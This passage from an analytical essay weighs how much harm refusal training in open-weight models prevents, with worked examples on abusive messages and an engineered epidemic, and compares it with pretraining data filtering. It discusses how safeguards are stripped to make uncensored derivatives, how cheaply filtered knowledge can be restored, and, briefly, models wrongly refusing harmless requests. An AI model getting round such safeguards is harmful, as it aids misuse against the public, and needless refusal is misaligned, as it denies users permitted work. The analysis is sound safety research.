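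Abusive messages to an acquaintance are a frequent and fairly mild harm. Writing one takes no skill, so *u* might be 0.9. Someone acting in anger will probably use whatever model is already installed, so *s* might be 0.8. The request is hard to disguise because the text itself is abusive, so *r* might also be 0.8. But *d* is probably high, perhaps 0.7, because someone who is refused can write the message themselves.

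With these assumed values, refusals prevent about 17 per cent of the harm. If people would otherwise send 100,000 such messages a year with the help of open-weight models, refusals would stop about 17,000. The result depends heavily on how many angry people write their own messages when a model refuses. If nine in ten do, refusals would stop fewer than 6,000.

A man-made epidemic, by contrast, is unlikely but could kill many people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The difference is 0.95 percentage points, or 950 expected deaths a year if such an epidemic killed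 100,000 people.

If all of this added risk came through open-weight models and the unfavourable values applied, refusals would prevent between two and three expected deaths a year, and about 947 would remain. Even 0.3 is probably too high for *u*, because someone who spends months on a biological weapon is hardly a casual misuser.

A different kind of model, from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It estimates harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the average chance of success and the damage from a success. The chance of success rises with the time a person spends, and safeguards lower it by using up some of that time. If someone could reach a given chance of success in 100 hours without safeguards, and getting round the safeguards takes 20, they now need 120.

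Clymer and colleagues designed their model for assistants that a company hosts, where account bans and regular fixes can keep adding to the effort that misuse takes. With open weights, refusals add no further effort once the person has an uncensored derivative. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks. If finding a derivative takes an hour, it adds little more than 1 per cent to two 40-hour weeks of work, which will stop almost nobody. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but this conclusion doesn't depend on precise values.

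Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey lowered their median forecast from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent when they assumed certain safeguards were in place, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. Those safeguards included keeping the weights of leading models private, protecting against jailbreaks, and legally requiring screening of DNA orders, so none of the reduction can be credited to refusals in open-weight models.

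The risk forecasts are shaky. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues described in the previous section. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with language models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Refusals probably don't explain the low figure, because the organisers had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the relevant models. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They estimated that the risk would be 0.7 per cent if a later trial were to find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

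Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Most participants in the institute's earlier survey didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. The figure of 950 deaths could therefore be far too high or too low. Whatever the true number, refusals would prevent 0.3 per cent of the deaths under the unfavourable values.

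### Justifying the training and justifying the release

Preventing even a small fraction of a large harm can be worthwhile. In the epidemic example, refusals save an expected two or three lives a year, and in the other example they stop thousands of abusive messages. Refusal training is a small part of building a model, so benefits of this size could easily justify it. The main drawback may be that the model wrongly refuses some harmless requests.

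Whether to release the weights is a separate question, which depends on the harm that refusals don't prevent and the benefit of release. Let *H* be the harm that a model would do if it never refused, *f* the fraction of that harm that refusals prevent, and *B* the benefit of releasing it, measured in the same units as *H*. Release does more good than harm if (1 − *f*) × *H* is less than *B*.

If *H* is less than *B*, the developer can justify the release without counting on refusals. Refusals change the answer only if *H* lies between *B* and *B* ÷ (1 − *f*). The harm can therefore exceed the benefit by no more than 43 per cent in the favourable case, about 5 per cent in the middle case and about 0.3 per cent in the unfavourable case.

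Nobody can estimate the harms and benefits of a new model to within 5 per cent. Even the 43 per cent margin is small compared with the uncertainty about *f*, which differs by a factor of six between the favourable and middle cases. A developer who counted on refusals to make the benefits exceed the harms would be relying on the least certain number in the calculation. *f* is also likely to fall after release, as uncensored derivatives appear, and the developer can't then withdraw the weights.

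A model that would be dangerous without refusals is therefore, in practice, dangerous even with them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its likely modifications, including uncensored versions. They recommend restricted or staged access for models above that level of risk, and no release at all for the most dangerous ones. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so tests of the safeguarded version will miss more of the danger as models grow.

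Staged access only postpones the problem. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, whose developer let vetted security partners evaluate the model before publishing the weights. This gave the developer time to find reasons not to publish, but after it published the weights, other people made uncensored derivatives.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss followed the same logic as the framework. Wallace and colleagues found that even the versions altered for harmful tasks performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its "High" threshold. That comparison would have supported the release equally well even if the published version had never refused anything.

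### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Unlike refusal training, filtering the training data limits what a model knows rather than how it responds. An uncensored derivative of a filtered model will answer a dangerous question, but it may not have the knowledge to answer it well. Filtering can therefore hinder determined misusers as well as casual ones, whichever version they run. The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. The other is an audit in which testers with full access to the weights can measure what a modified version could do.

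The institute's main evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study it carried out with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text about dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to pick out suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

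The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens. The tenfold advantage over later defences, mentioned in the first section, comes from this test.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable text were already available. In their own experiments on protein models, restoring the lost performance cost about $80 even for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text is the main obstacle, since assembling good material on a dangerous subject could take tens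 of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the filtered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that their measured resistance may be largely an artefact. As with refusals, one capable team could also restore the missing knowledge and share the result with everyone else.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. They were also small and had no training as chatbots. Casper and colleagues note that a filter OpenAI tested on gpt-oss was ineffective, so success may depend on the details of the filtering. Other methods might add to the protection. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during training. In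 a model with one billion weights, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering's effect does not depend on the formula's *u* or *s*. Suppose that 50 per cent of some severe harm requires knowledge the model lacks, and that in 40 per cent of those cases the misuser can neither restore that knowledge nor find it elsewhere. Filtering would then prevent 20 per cent of the harm, compared with 0.3 per cent for refusals in the unfavourable case. The 50 and 40 per cent figures are invented, and the 40 per cent figure would be much lower if Rosati and colleagues are right.

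Refusals work better than data filtering against abusive messages, because writing such messages takes no specialised knowledge that a developer could filter out. In the example above, refusals prevented 17 per cent of the harm. A developer can use both methods, because it filters the data before training and teaches the model to refuse afterwards.
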